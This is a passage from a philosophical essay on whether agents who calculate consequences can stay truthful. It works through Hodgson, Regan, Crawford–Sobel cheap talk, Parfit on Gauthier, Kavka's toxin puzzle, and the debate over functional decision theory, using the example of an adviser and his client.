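Piper thinks both answers beg the question. People may well expect the truth in a society that already has a practice of truthfulness, but Hodgson denied that known act-utilitarians could have such a practice. In a later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she says that a refutation of his argument would have to show that act-utilitarians could establish one.

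She also thinks that Lewis and Gibbard make the problem too easy by giving their agents only two options. If nothing that utilitarians tell each other creates expectations, a man who has "agreed" to play tennis might go to the courts or stay at home, but he might also walk the dog, break a window or do a headstand. She doesn't think the practice could begin by accident either. If someone happens to keep a promise, his act does good as a kept promise only if it satisfies or arouses somebody's expectations. Nobody expected him to keep it, so she concludes that it can't have had the best consequences as a kept promise and can't teach anyone to expect promises to be kept.

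She is right that Lewis doesn't explain how truthfulness would begin among people with no history. But Hodgson concluded that perfect utilitarians would lose the benefits of communication, and one consistent case in which they keep those benefits is enough to refute that. Suppose everyone in an English-speaking town became a perfect act-utilitarian overnight and the local newspaper announced it. The next morning they would all still know which bus people meant by "bus 4". If each expected the others to keep using the words in the same way, each would have a reason to do so too.

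Piper considers something close to this and expects chaos, since people would discover that their neighbours no longer hold the convictions they had been counting on. That might happen, and act-utilitarianism doesn't rule it out. But if the townspeople expect chaos, their beliefs about one another will be the reason, and utilitarian calculation doesn't require them to hold those beliefs.

Her argument about the accidental promise is less convincing. Even if the person who kept the promise did no good by keeping it, others may notice that he did what he said he would and learn from that.

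### Whether people can learn whom to believe

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) finds a hidden assumption in a related argument of Hodgson's about punishment. The argument concerns a ruler, Rex, whom everybody knows to be an act-utilitarian and whose only reason to punish is to deter later crimes. Hodgson argues that if everyone knows which possible crime is the last, Rex will never punish, by the same backward reasoning that kept the client from relying on the adviser when both knew which dealing was the last.

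Regan replies that Hodgson assumes nothing Rex does could change what criminals expect. If that were true, punishment would be pointless, and a utilitarian would be right to avoid it. If criminals can learn from what Rex does, then Hodgson hasn't shown that Rex can't deter them. Regan regards truth-telling and promising as the easiest of the problems Hodgson raises, because everyone involved in them has the same goal.

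The reply also applies to Lewis's buttons. Suppose the two people play every day. At first the second person ignores the messages and presses at random, but each evening she finds out which colour the first had pressed. He reports his choice truthfully ten days running. If his reports had nothing to do with his choices, the chance of ten correct ones would be 1 in 1,024, so on the eleventh day she has a good reason to press the colour he names. He lost nothing by making the ten reports, and she might have learned something from them, so by his calculation they were better than talking at random.

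But it doesn't favour them over ten false reports, because she could learn just as quickly to press the button he didn't name. "Red" would come to mean green between them, and by Lewis's account he would be telling the truth in an unusual language. Either way, she also has to expect his future reports to resemble his past ones. Hodgson doesn't mention this expectation when he describes his utilitarians, but it would be strange to deny it to people he calls perfectly rational.

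### Truth and babble as equilibria

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they cost nothing to send, can't be checked and don't commit anyone to anything. Suppose a figure is equally likely to be sound or unsound. An adviser knows which it is, and his client must decide whether to use it. Each gets 10 if she uses a sound figure or discards an unsound one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows their expected payoffs.

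| | Client believes him | Client ignores him | Client assumes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser tells the truth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Adviser talks at random | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adviser says the opposite | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If he tells the truth and she believes him, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for him to talk at random while she ignores him, which economists call babbling. Neither can gain by changing alone here either, because she learns nothing from random talk and he cannot influence her while she ignores him. Hodgson correctly shows that babbling is possible in this game, but he treats it as the only possible outcome.

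Babbling is also fragile. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the client believes the adviser, a 1 per cent chance that she assumes the opposite, and otherwise she ignores him. The truth is then worth 5.05 and a falsehood 4.95. Singer had suggested that a utilitarian would be at least slightly more likely to tell the truth than not, and that this would break the impasse. The handout raises the reasonable question of why that would be so. The payoffs provide no reason, since the table stays the same when its rows and columns are both reversed. But the adviser and client grew up speaking a language, and people who hear "it's sound" are far more likely to believe it than to conclude that it isn't.

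### Two footballers

Sometimes the worse of two equilibria is robust. In *The Logic of Team Reasoning* (2003), the economist Robert Sugden gives the example of two footballers on the same team. One has the ball and must pass left or right, and the other must run left or right at the same moment. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left and an 11 per cent chance if both go right, but no chance if they go different ways. Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo.

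Nearly everyone can see that both should go right. But a player who calculates needs to know how likely his teammate is to go right. Going right is better if that probability is above 10/21, or about 48 per cent. To estimate it, he has to consider what his teammate thinks he will do, and that depends on what his teammate thinks he thinks, as in Hodgson's circle. If each is sure the other will go left, each calculates correctly that he should go left too.

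Assuming even odds does not always lead two calculating players to the same side. A defender of calculation might suggest that a player who has no idea what the other will do should put the chance of his going right at one half. That is above 48 per cent, so both would go right. But suppose a pass to the left still gives a 2 per cent chance of a goal when the other player has run right. At even odds, the passer expects a 6 per cent chance of a goal from going left and 5.5 per cent from going right, so he passes left. The runner expects 6.5 per cent from going right and 5 per cent from going left, so he runs right. They end up with a 2 per cent chance of scoring, when they would have had 11 per cent if both had gone right.

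Regan makes a similar point with two agents called Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done what act-utilitarianism requires, because pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" here, since everyone can obey it perfectly and produce either 10 or 6. He considers the objection that both should obviously push, and replies that this may be so, but act-utilitarianism isn't what makes it obvious.

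Sugden explains the obvious answer by team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what he will probably do?" Both going right is the best combination, so each does his part in it. Neither has to predict what the other will do, but each needs to think that the other is reasoning as a team member.

Regan deals with this requirement in a theory he calls co-operative utilitarianism. An agent first identifies the other people who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results. He then does his part in the best plan for that group, given how everybody else will behave. If only three of ten colleagues would join in, he follows the best plan for those three and takes the behavior of the other seven as given. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed a similar proposal by Roy Harrod as either circular or self-contradictory. The idea can seem circular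 because whether I count as cooperating depends on whether I have identified the others, and whether they count depends on whether they have identified me. Regan thinks the idea is sound, but admits that proving it takes difficult arguments.

If the adviser and client use team reasoning, they will choose truth and belief, worth 10, over babbling, worth 5. They give up nothing by doing so, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximisation requires people to pass up gains from cheating. But team reasoning can't settle which of the two corners of the table worth 10 to choose, so the adviser and client also need a convention about what the words mean. And if they get to the truth by team reasoning, they still have the utilitarian's goal, but they are no longer deciding each statement by its own expected utility given what the other will probably do.

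### When speaker and hearer want different things

Hodgson's people all want the same results, an advantage that real speakers often lack. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what happens when speaker and listener want different results. In their best-known example, the truth is a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This could be the share of her savings that a client should put into a fund. Only her adviser knows the number. She wants to invest exactly that share, but he wants her to invest a share higher by b. Each loses the square of the difference between the share she invests and the share they wanted.

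If she believed whatever he said, he would add b to the number, or as much of b as the top of the scale allowed. This is true however small b is, so complete truthfulness is not an equilibrium for any b above zero. But he can still tell her something if his message is vague enough. Suppose he says only whether the number is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at a. On hearing "low" she invests a/2, the middle of the lower range, and on hearing "high" she invests (1 + a)/2. The line can hold only if an adviser whose number is exactly a doesn't mind which he says. His preferred share, a + b, must then lie halfway between her two responses:

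a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], so a = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and she invests 0.15 if he says "low" and 0.65 if he says "high". If the true number is 0.25, he would like her to invest 0.35. The low investment misses this by 0.2 and the high one by 0.3, so he truthfully says "low". If the number is 0.35, he would like her to invest 0.45. The high investment is now closer, so he truthfully says "high".

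She could not trust more precise messages, because he would sometimes gain by lying. Two categories are possible only if b is below ¼, and three only if b is below 1/12. When b is 0.01, there can be as many as seven. If b is above ¼, he can tell her nothing that she should believe. At every level of b, there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which his words carry no information and she ignores them. He can therefore convey even vague truths only if both of them expect his words to mean something.

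As in the trust game, the adviser loses by this too. When b is 0.1, the client's average loss is about 0.083 if she learns nothing, 0.031 with two messages, and zero if she learns the exact number. The adviser's average loss is about 0.041 with two messages, but it would be 0.01 if the client always knew the exact number.

In this model the calculating adviser doesn't lie, but the person he advises can rely on him only for imprecise answers. On some questions she can't rely on him even for those. If she asks whether he has checked a figure, and he wants her to think he has whether or not it is true, he will say "yes" either way unless he has something to lose by a false "yes", so she can learn nothing from his answer.

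### Sidgwick's secret

The calculators could try to avoid these difficulties by keeping their calculations secret. Sidgwick considered this in *The Methods of Ethics*, in passages that Piper quotes. He thought that in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a false statement while admitting that others in the same position should not make it. Everyone would accept the same reasons, so the exception would become part of the public rule. In actual society, however, announcing a complicated exception might weaken people's honesty more than it improved it. A utilitarian might then find that a lie was right only because it was secret. Sidgwick saw that the opinion that secrecy could make a lie right would also do harm if it spread, and concluded that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

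Philosophers often object that people can live together by a moral principle only if they can acknowledge it publicly. Piper adds that a utilitarian has to conceal his principles as well as his lies. If his neighbours know that he is a utilitarian, they may be able to work out when breaking a rule would do the most good, and so when he will secretly break it. If he confides in his closest friend, the friend will realise that this openness is itself a policy, which would end if it stopped doing good. The friend also can't be sure that the utilitarian's advice to do one thing isn't meant to get him to do another. Piper concludes that a consistent utilitarian regards himself as the only adult in a community of children.

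She thinks this would be true even in an ideal community, partly because she accepts Hodgson's argument. If Lewis is right that known utilitarians could keep a convention of truthfulness, that part of her case is much weaker. The friend's doubts remain, because he doesn't share the utilitarian's aims and can't easily tell where they differ from his own.

An adviser who admits that he lies whenever lying has the higher expected utility can still be worth listening to. Suppose he checks 80 per cent of his figures, and a client asks whether he checked a particular one. When he hasn't, lying has the higher expected utility half the time, and otherwise he admits it. Out of 100 answers, he then says "yes" 90 times, and 80 of those are true. A client who knows all this can be 89 per cent sure after a "yes" that he checked the figure, compared with 80 per cent before she asked, and certain after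 a "no" that he didn't. If he never lied, a "yes" would also make her certain.

As with the hidden exceptions discussed earlier, whether people can believe someone who calculates every statement depends largely on whether they can tell when he would gain by lying. A tourist who asks him the way to the station can usually believe him, since he has nothing to gain by misdirecting her. A client who knows that the check would take him all afternoon should believe him much less when he says he has done it.

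The announcement also defeats many of the lies it was meant to permit. If a doctor says in advance that she will call any tumour harmless when the truth would frighten the patient, she can no longer comfort him by calling his tumour harmless, even if it is. Someone who announces "I never lie to clients" doesn't have this problem, because his word becomes more useful as more people know and believe the announcement. Someone who wants the full benefit of lying when it would do more good than telling the truth therefore needs Sidgwick's secrecy.

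### What Hodgson's argument proves

Regan gives a general argument that Hodgson claimed too much. If a group's pattern of behaviour has the best results the group could achieve, no member can do more good by changing his own act while the others carry on, because the new pattern would then be better than the best. So each member is already doing what act-utilitarianism requires. If general truthfulness is the best pattern for a group of utilitarians, they can all be truthful without breaking their principle, and Hodgson has not proved that people who calculate can't communicate.

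But babbling passes a similar test in the table, as going left does for the footballers. Nobody can improve the result by changing alone, so a person who considers only his own next act may find no reason to leave the worse pattern. The adviser and client need some further reason to expect truth and belief, such as a common language, a record of accurate reports or a habit of thinking as a team. Calculation can use these expectations, and it can help to create them when people learn from experience, but it can't produce them by itself.

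Utilitarians who share every aim could continue to expect the truth from one another indefinitely, because they would seldom gain by lying. Among people with different aims, each lie that benefits the speaker gives hearers a little more reason to doubt the next statement. A speaker who calculates when to lie has little reason of his own to restore their trust unless he expects to deal with them again.

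## Whether it is rational to stay honest when a lie would pay

Suppose the client in the one-off trust game interviewed several advisers and hired one because she judged that he would tell her the truth. She asks him whether he has checked the figure, and he has not. If he admits it and does the check, each gets 40. If he says "yes", he gets 50 and she loses 20. She will never find out, they will never meet again, and nobody else will hear of it, so lying leaves him 10 better off.

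Under causal decision theory, an agent should pick the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, so he should lie. His answer can't affect her decision to hire him, because she has already made it. But she would not knowingly have hired an adviser who reasons this way. If she reads people correctly nine times in ten, an honest adviser can expect 36 from going to the interview and a liar only 5. So he has an excellent reason to be honest when he walks into the interview, but it has apparently gone by the time she asks about the figure.

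### Parfit's reply to Gauthier

Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if we can expect to do best by having it, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. If honesty is such a disposition, then staying honest is rational even when a lie would pay. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like honesty, but denies that this makes it rational to act on that disposition.

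His main example is about threats. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide what he is like. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both to pieces unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's principle seems to imply that it is rational for the second man to keep the coconut and die.

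Parfit considers three versions of the principle. They differ over what must be true of a disposition for acting on it to be rational.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | The coconut | The coconut, if ignoring threats once saved his life | The adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) he acquired it because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Tell the truth |
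| (B) he still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better | Hand it over | Refuse and die | Tell the truth |
| (C) he has reason to believe that having it is making his life go better now | Hand it over | Hand it over | Lie |

Gauthier at first accepted what (A) implies about the coconut. He later moved to (B), which excuses a man from acting on his disposition if he has learned that acquiring it was a mistake. Parfit then changes the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition was therefore good for him on the whole, and (B) implies that he should die for a coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so the man would soon be free if he gave in.

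Version (C) avoids this result, but it no longer supports honesty. The adviser's honesty helped him during the interview but now leaves him 10 worse off, so he would do best to lose it just long enough to say "yes". Gauthier could reply that the adviser may be negotiating with a new client while he answers the old one, and Parfit accepts that the argument may then apply. But people could also break some promises quickly and in secret, with no new agreement in prospect.

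Even under (C), too many acts may count as rational. In an example Parfit names after Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing, since the robber already knows the man is insane, but Gauthier has to call it rational because it results from a disposition that is doing the man a great deal of good.

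A defender of Gauthier might say that the man couldn't help what he did, and that an honest adviser can't help telling the truth. Parfit replies that a strong disposition may excuse an act but cannot make it rational.

Parfit finds the principle more plausible for promises than for threats. If we have gained from being trustworthy, he says, we may think it rational to stay trustworthy when it becomes a burden, and it makes sense to talk of commitment. But it makes little sense to say that a man should die for a coconut because ignoring threats once saved his life. This may be because the adviser owes the client something, whereas the man on the island owes the bomber nothing. If so, the principle seems plausible for promises partly because we already think people ought to keep them. That would not help Gauthier, who wanted to show that keeping promises is rational without assuming any morality.

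### Whether a useful belief about rationality is true

Gauthier also argued that we would do better if we accepted his view. He originally assumed the standard theory that an act is rational if we can expect it to be best for us. That theory implies that it is rational to adopt whatever view of rationality will benefit us most. Because he thought his own view would do this, he concluded that it was true.

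Shelly Kagan, as Parfit reports, objects that the standard theory and Gauthier's are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. Either way, Gauthier's argument fails to support his conclusion.

He later dropped the first step and argued directly that accepting his view would be better for us. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful without being true. Suppose a demon rewarded everyone who believed that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. We would have a good reason to acquire this belief, but the rewards would not be evidence for it. Similarly, the adviser may have a good reason to get himself to believe that honesty is always rational, since clients will then hire him. If that is his only reason, the belief may be what Parfit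 calls a useful illusion.

Another of Gauthier's arguments came out of a dispute with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy doesn't require the acts. The adviser needed to be disposed to tell the truth to get the job. Telling the truth now is a side effect of that disposition, and an unwelcome one if he cares only about his own gain.

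So a person can follow the standard theory, make himself honest because he will do better that way, and then do things that are irrational by that theory. Parfit accepts this consequence. Acquiring the disposition is one of the acts that would be best for the adviser, so he is irrational if he could acquire it and doesn't. If he does acquire it, he will be irrational later, when he turns down the extra 10. He can't avoid both kinds of irrationality, and by the standard theory he should choose the honest disposition because it is worth more.

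### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that suggests the adviser may not be able to follow this advice himself. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, and you may keep it whether or not you drink. You may not use hypnosis, or make a side bet that would give you a reason to drink.

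Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so if you expect to be reasonable tomorrow, you expect not to drink. It is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do something you expect not to do. Kavka concluded that we can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us, and that we also need a reason to do what we intend.

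An adviser who accepts causal decision theory faces the same difficulty at the interview. He would benefit from intending to tell the truth, but he can foresee that a lie will be worth 10 more than the truth when the client asks. If he knows himself well, he would be lying if he said "I will tell you the truth", and she may notice.

Gauthier made a similar point about deterrence, saying that we could not intend to retaliate if we thought retaliation irrational. Parfit objects that people can sometimes acquire a disposition to do what they think irrational, as the man with the drug did. And even if we needed to believe that retaliation was rational, acquiring that belief would not be easy when our only reason to hold it is that holding it would benefit us. But Parfit finds the claim fairly plausible for trustworthiness. To intend to keep promises that will leave us worse off, we may have to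 believe that keeping them is rational.

The puzzle suggests that the adviser can intend to be honest only if he has a reason for honesty that will still apply when the client asks her question. Drinking the toxin does nobody any good, but a truthful answer greatly benefits the client. An adviser who cares enough about that benefit, or who simply dislikes lying, can intend to tell the truth without difficulty.

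### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen thought that having made a plan could itself be a reason to carry it out. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he distinguished several ways of dealing with a plan that one will later be tempted to abandon. A myopic adviser plans to be honest without foreseeing the temptation, and lies when it comes. A sophisticated adviser foresees that he would lie, so he considers only plans that he would carry out. A resolute adviser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it.

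Suppose the client predicts perfectly what each adviser will do. She turns the myopic adviser away, although he intends at the interview to be honest. The sophisticated adviser can get the job only if he makes lying impossible. He might pay a colleague 5 to send her the record of every check, which would leave him with 35. The resolute adviser needs no such arrangement and gets 40. McClennen defends resolute choice by arguing that people who can manage it do better by their own standards, because they don't have to pay to restrict their own later choices.

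The obvious objection is that this ignores the reasons the adviser has now. When the client asks her question, the plan has already got him the job, and lying would bring him 50 rather than 40. Parfit raises this objection to Gauthier's defense of a deterrer who carries out a disastrous threat because her policy depended on her willingness to do so. He asks, "But why should she remain faithful now?"

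McClennen can answer that the adviser has learned nothing since the interview that he hadn't already allowed for. When he judged the honest plan best, he knew that he might get the job and then be tempted to lie. He therefore differs from someone who abandons a plan because of unexpected news. But at the interview, she had yet to decide whether to hire him, and her decision depended on what he was like. Now that he has the job, being honest can no longer affect that decision.

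An adviser who cares only about his own payoff differs from someone who has resolved to leave a party after one drink. The partygoer wants a second drink at the time but will be glad the next morning if he refused it, so his resolution protects him from a desire that will pass. The adviser will never be glad that he told the truth. He will be glad that he seemed likely to tell it, but he could have seemed so and still lied for the extra 10. So McClennen gives him a good reason to wish that he were resolute, but a weaker reason to be resolute when the client asks.

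### Harsanyi's joint strategy

The economist John Harsanyi applied a similar idea to morality. In "Rule Utilitarianism and Decision Theory" (1977), he treated act and rule utilitarianism as different decision problems. An act-utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given and chooses the act that will do the most good. Rule-utilitarians choose the single strategy that would do the most good if they all followed it, and they must count its effects on what other people expect. If everyone knows that utilitarians keep their promises, people can make plans that depend on those promises, and Harsanyi thought this assurance was an important part of a rule's value.

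In the version of the trust game where a lie helps outsiders, an act-utilitarian lies, because the lie brings 90 in total and the truth 80. A rule-utilitarian tells the truth, because clients would stay away if they knew that all advisers lied in such cases.

The strategy still need not be honest in every case. Suppose a lie helps outsiders in only one dealing out of ten, and clients can't tell which. If advisers lie only in that one, a client who relies on her adviser can expect 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20, or 34, so she still has reason to rely on him. Ten dealings now bring 9 × 80 + 90, or 810, compared with 800 if advisers never lie. The joint strategy therefore includes the lie, unless clients take precautions against it. If each client spends 2 on precautions that don't prevent the lies, the total falls to 790 and honesty is better again.

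In his thesis *The Theory of Rational Decision and the Foundations of Ethics*, Sowden (1983) grants that Harsanyi clarifies the difference between the two kinds of utilitarianism. But he denies that Harsanyi has shown rule-utilitarianism to be a significant improvement, because he thinks it may still recommend the acts that make people object to act-utilitarianism. The strategy worth 810 partly supports his doubt. The deceived client still loses 20, and the rule allows this because clients will not change their behaviour enough for the lie's harms to outweigh its benefits.

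Harsanyi's rule-utilitarians must also stick to their strategy after the client has relied on them, even though a lie would then do more good. An act-utilitarian will ask why they should, just as Parfit asks why the deterrer should stay faithful.

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory on the same case

A more radical reply is that causal decision theory is wrong about what the adviser should do, and that telling the truth is the rational act even now. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories in which a rational agent maximises expected utility. The theories differ in what else the agent should imagine changing when he imagines choosing differently.

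When a person imagines acting differently, causal decision theory has him change only what the act would cause. Under evidential decision theory, he considers what he should expect to be true if he learned that he had done it. Functional decision theory treats his decision as the output of a procedure, much as 7,336 is the output of a calculator adding 6,288 and 1,048. If someone else has an accurate model of the procedure, the model will probably give the same output, so when he imagines deciding differently, he should imagine the model's prediction being different too.

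To see how the theories differ, suppose first that the adviser must seal his answer in an envelope before he learns whether the client has hired him. She has already decided by working out how he would reason, which she gets right nine times in ten. If she turned him away, he gets nothing.

A causal decision theorist says that she has either hired him or not. If the chance that she has is h, a lie is worth 50h and the truth 40h, so he should lie. An evidential decision theorist says that if he writes the truth, she has probably foreseen this and hired him:

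truth: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36

lie: 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5

So he should write the truth. This argument would fail if he already knew exactly how he was disposed to answer, because writing the answer down would then tell him nothing new. A functional decision theorist does the same calculation, but does it because the prediction depends on the procedure he is using.

Now suppose, as in the original case, that he knows she has hired him. For the evidential decision theorist, his answer is then no longer evidence about whether he has the job, so he compares 50 with 40 and lies. The functional decision theorist still compares 36 with 5. He knows that he has the job, but he reasons that if his procedure produced a lie here, she would probably have foreseen it and turned him away.

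| Theory | He doesn't know whether she hired him | He knows that she did |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Lie | Lie |
| Evidential | Truth | Lie |
| Functional | Truth | Truth |

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate what an agent can expect to gain from two open boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time foresaw that the agent would take only that box on seeing both full, and is otherwise empty. The agent sees both full. If his procedure is to leave the $1,000 behind, he can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000, or $990,010, since he takes the $1,000 if the second box is empty. If his procedure is to take both, he can expect $11,000. They therefore recommend leaving the $1,000, even though he can see that he would lose nothing by taking it. They point out that this choice has the same structure as paying the driver who rescued you from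 the desert.

Functional decision theory does not assume that the adviser's answer can affect the past, and it does not forbid lying. If the client is right nine times in ten, the adviser should lie if that would gain him more than 320, because a tenth of 360 is already 36.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives the same answer in this case, because "tell the truth if she hires me" was the best policy before the interview. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe functional decision theory as a generalisation of Dai's theory. Christiano's test gives this result when the client always predicts correctly.

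The theories can also disagree when nobody predicts anything. Suppose two advisers exchange figures once, with the same payoffs as before: 40 each if both are honest, 0 each if both cheat, and, if only one cheats, 50 for the cheat and −20 for the other. One adviser thinks there is a chance c that the other reasons exactly as he does and will make the same decision. If not, he thinks the other is equally likely to be honest or to cheat. Under causal decision theory he should cheat, because cheating is better for him whatever the other does. Under the evidential and functional theories, honesty is worth 40c + 10(1 − c) and cheating is worth 25(1 − c), so he should be honest if c is above 3/11, or about 27 per cent.

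### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think he should tell the truth

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments that each apply to the adviser. One is that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave as though you had, and so avoid paying to be bound. Before the interview, an adviser who follows causal decision theory would pay up to 31 to force himself to be honest, since being bound would raise his expected payoff from 5 to 36.

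An evidential adviser would pay to avoid information. If the envelope is still sealed when he answers, he expects a payoff of 36. If he is going to learn that he has the job before he answers, he expects to lie. The client will probably foresee this, so his expected payoff falls to 5. He would therefore pay up to 31 not to be told. It seems odd for a rational person to pay to stay ignorant of something so relevant to his choice.

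Their main argument is that people who follow functional decision theory get more of what they want. They suggest it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from the people you love for fear that being convinced of the correct theory would make them do worse. Parfit would presumably reply that being rational can sometimes be bad for us. He thinks this is no objection to a theory of rationality, since reasoning can be in our interests and still be bad.

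Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory does best if a mind-reader punishes people for holding it. They claim that their theory succeeds only in "fair" problems, where the result depends on what the agent does or would do and not on how he decides. The interview is fair because the client cares whether the adviser will tell the truth, not which theory he accepts. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

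### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can save yourself from ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter what would have happened to a liar at the interview, because the adviser already has the job.

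Schwarz also questions whether followers of the theory do better. Suppose the client interviews 100 honest advisers and 100 liars. She hires 90 of the honest advisers, who earn 40 each, and 10 of the liars, who earn 50 each. The honest advisers earn more in total, 3,600 against 500, but each liar she hires earns more than each honest adviser she hires. Schwarz thinks it somewhat fairer to compare how people do in the problems they face, however they came to face them, but he admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

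One reply, which a reader passed on to Schwarz from the forum LessWrong, is that the adviser making the decision may exist only in the client's prediction of how he would answer. His decision there would still affect whether the real adviser gets the job. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. That seems right for an ordinary adviser, since no client imagines him in enough detail for him to wonder whether he is real.

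A more technical objection is that the theory requires us to suppose something impossible, because what a procedure outputs is a mathematical fact and could not have been different. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a contradiction, so it would be equally true that the client would have turned the adviser away if his procedure had recommended lying and that she would have hired him. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, though they note that mathematicians reason about unproved claims that may be false. Schwarz asks why they don't have the adviser suppose something ordinary instead, namely that he is the kind of person who would lie here. That would be enough to produce the comparison between 36 and 5.

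He also suggests getting people to cooperate by changing what they care about, while leaving causal decision theory alone. Suppose the adviser weights the client's payoff by w relative to his own. The truth is then worth 40 + 40w to him, and the lie 50 − 20w. He tells the truth if w is above one sixth, and he does so because of what his answer will cause. He can also sincerely intend to tell the truth at the interview, so the toxin puzzle doesn't arise.

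Caring about the client's payoff is a much more ordinary reason for honesty, and probably closer to the one most honest advisers have. But it rules out only lies that hurt someone the adviser cares about. If the figure is sound and the lie doesn't hurt the client, caring about her payoff gives him no reason to turn down the extra 10.

### MacAskill's bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill objects that the theory can recommend an act that is certain to be worse than another. He proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that you should choose the best option when you know exactly what each one will bring. The adviser knows that a lie will bring him 50 and the truth 40, so by this principle he should lie.

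In MacAskill's example, breaking the principle does you much more harm. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person alive, and nobody will ever predict your choices again. According to functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though you can see the bomb in it.

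A defender can say that taking the left box was the better policy, because almost everyone who would take it finds it empty and saves $100. Even if you valued your life at a billion billion dollars, the risk would have cost you a ten-thousandth of a cent. But in this case you can see that the left box has a bomb in it. Schwarz says of his own blackmail example that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, and the same is probably true here.

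Many people who would pay the driver in the desert would not take the bomb, although both choices follow from the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that moral feelings may affect how we judge the desert case, because someone who doesn't pay betrays a person who saved his life. An adviser who lied would also betray someone, so the feeling that he should tell the truth is rather weak evidence for functional decision theory, as it was for Gauthier's principle.

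MacAskill also points out that people can predict us without modelling how we reason. The predictor might know only where you come from, and that Scots tend to leave the $1,000 behind while the English tend to take it. Similarly, the client might hire anyone who trained at a certain firm because most of its former staff are honest. Functional decision theory would probably treat this as a mere correlation and tell the adviser to lie. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, since the case for leaving the $1,000 never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. This seems less of a problem for honesty, because if the client looks only at the adviser's CV, being honest would not have helped him get the job.

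The theory's recommendation is less clear if she judges him by his manner. For example, liars may blush, and she may have learned to distrust people who blush without knowing how they reason. MacAskill objects that a tiny change in how she forms her impression could switch the advice from telling the truth to lying. He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. A foreign calculator that prints a minus sign before every positive answer may be computing something different, or people there may write plus as minus. Gauthier's approach avoids these difficulties because it depends only on what would have happened if the adviser had been disposed to lie. In this example, he would have blushed and she would have turned him away.

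MacAskill also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether they are assessing acts, agents or ways of deciding. Someone could be an honest adviser because 36 is more than 5, and still accept that there is reason to lie now because 50 is more than 40. Parfit holds this position, which needs no new decision theory.

### When nothing else depends on the speaker's policy

Gauthier, McClennen, Harsanyi, Dai, and Yudkowsky and Soares all give the adviser a reason to be honest only if the client's expectations depend on the adviser's disposition or other people tend to choose as the adviser does. If neither is true, the client will rely on him with the same probability h whatever his disposition, so honesty is worth 40h and lying is worth 50h.

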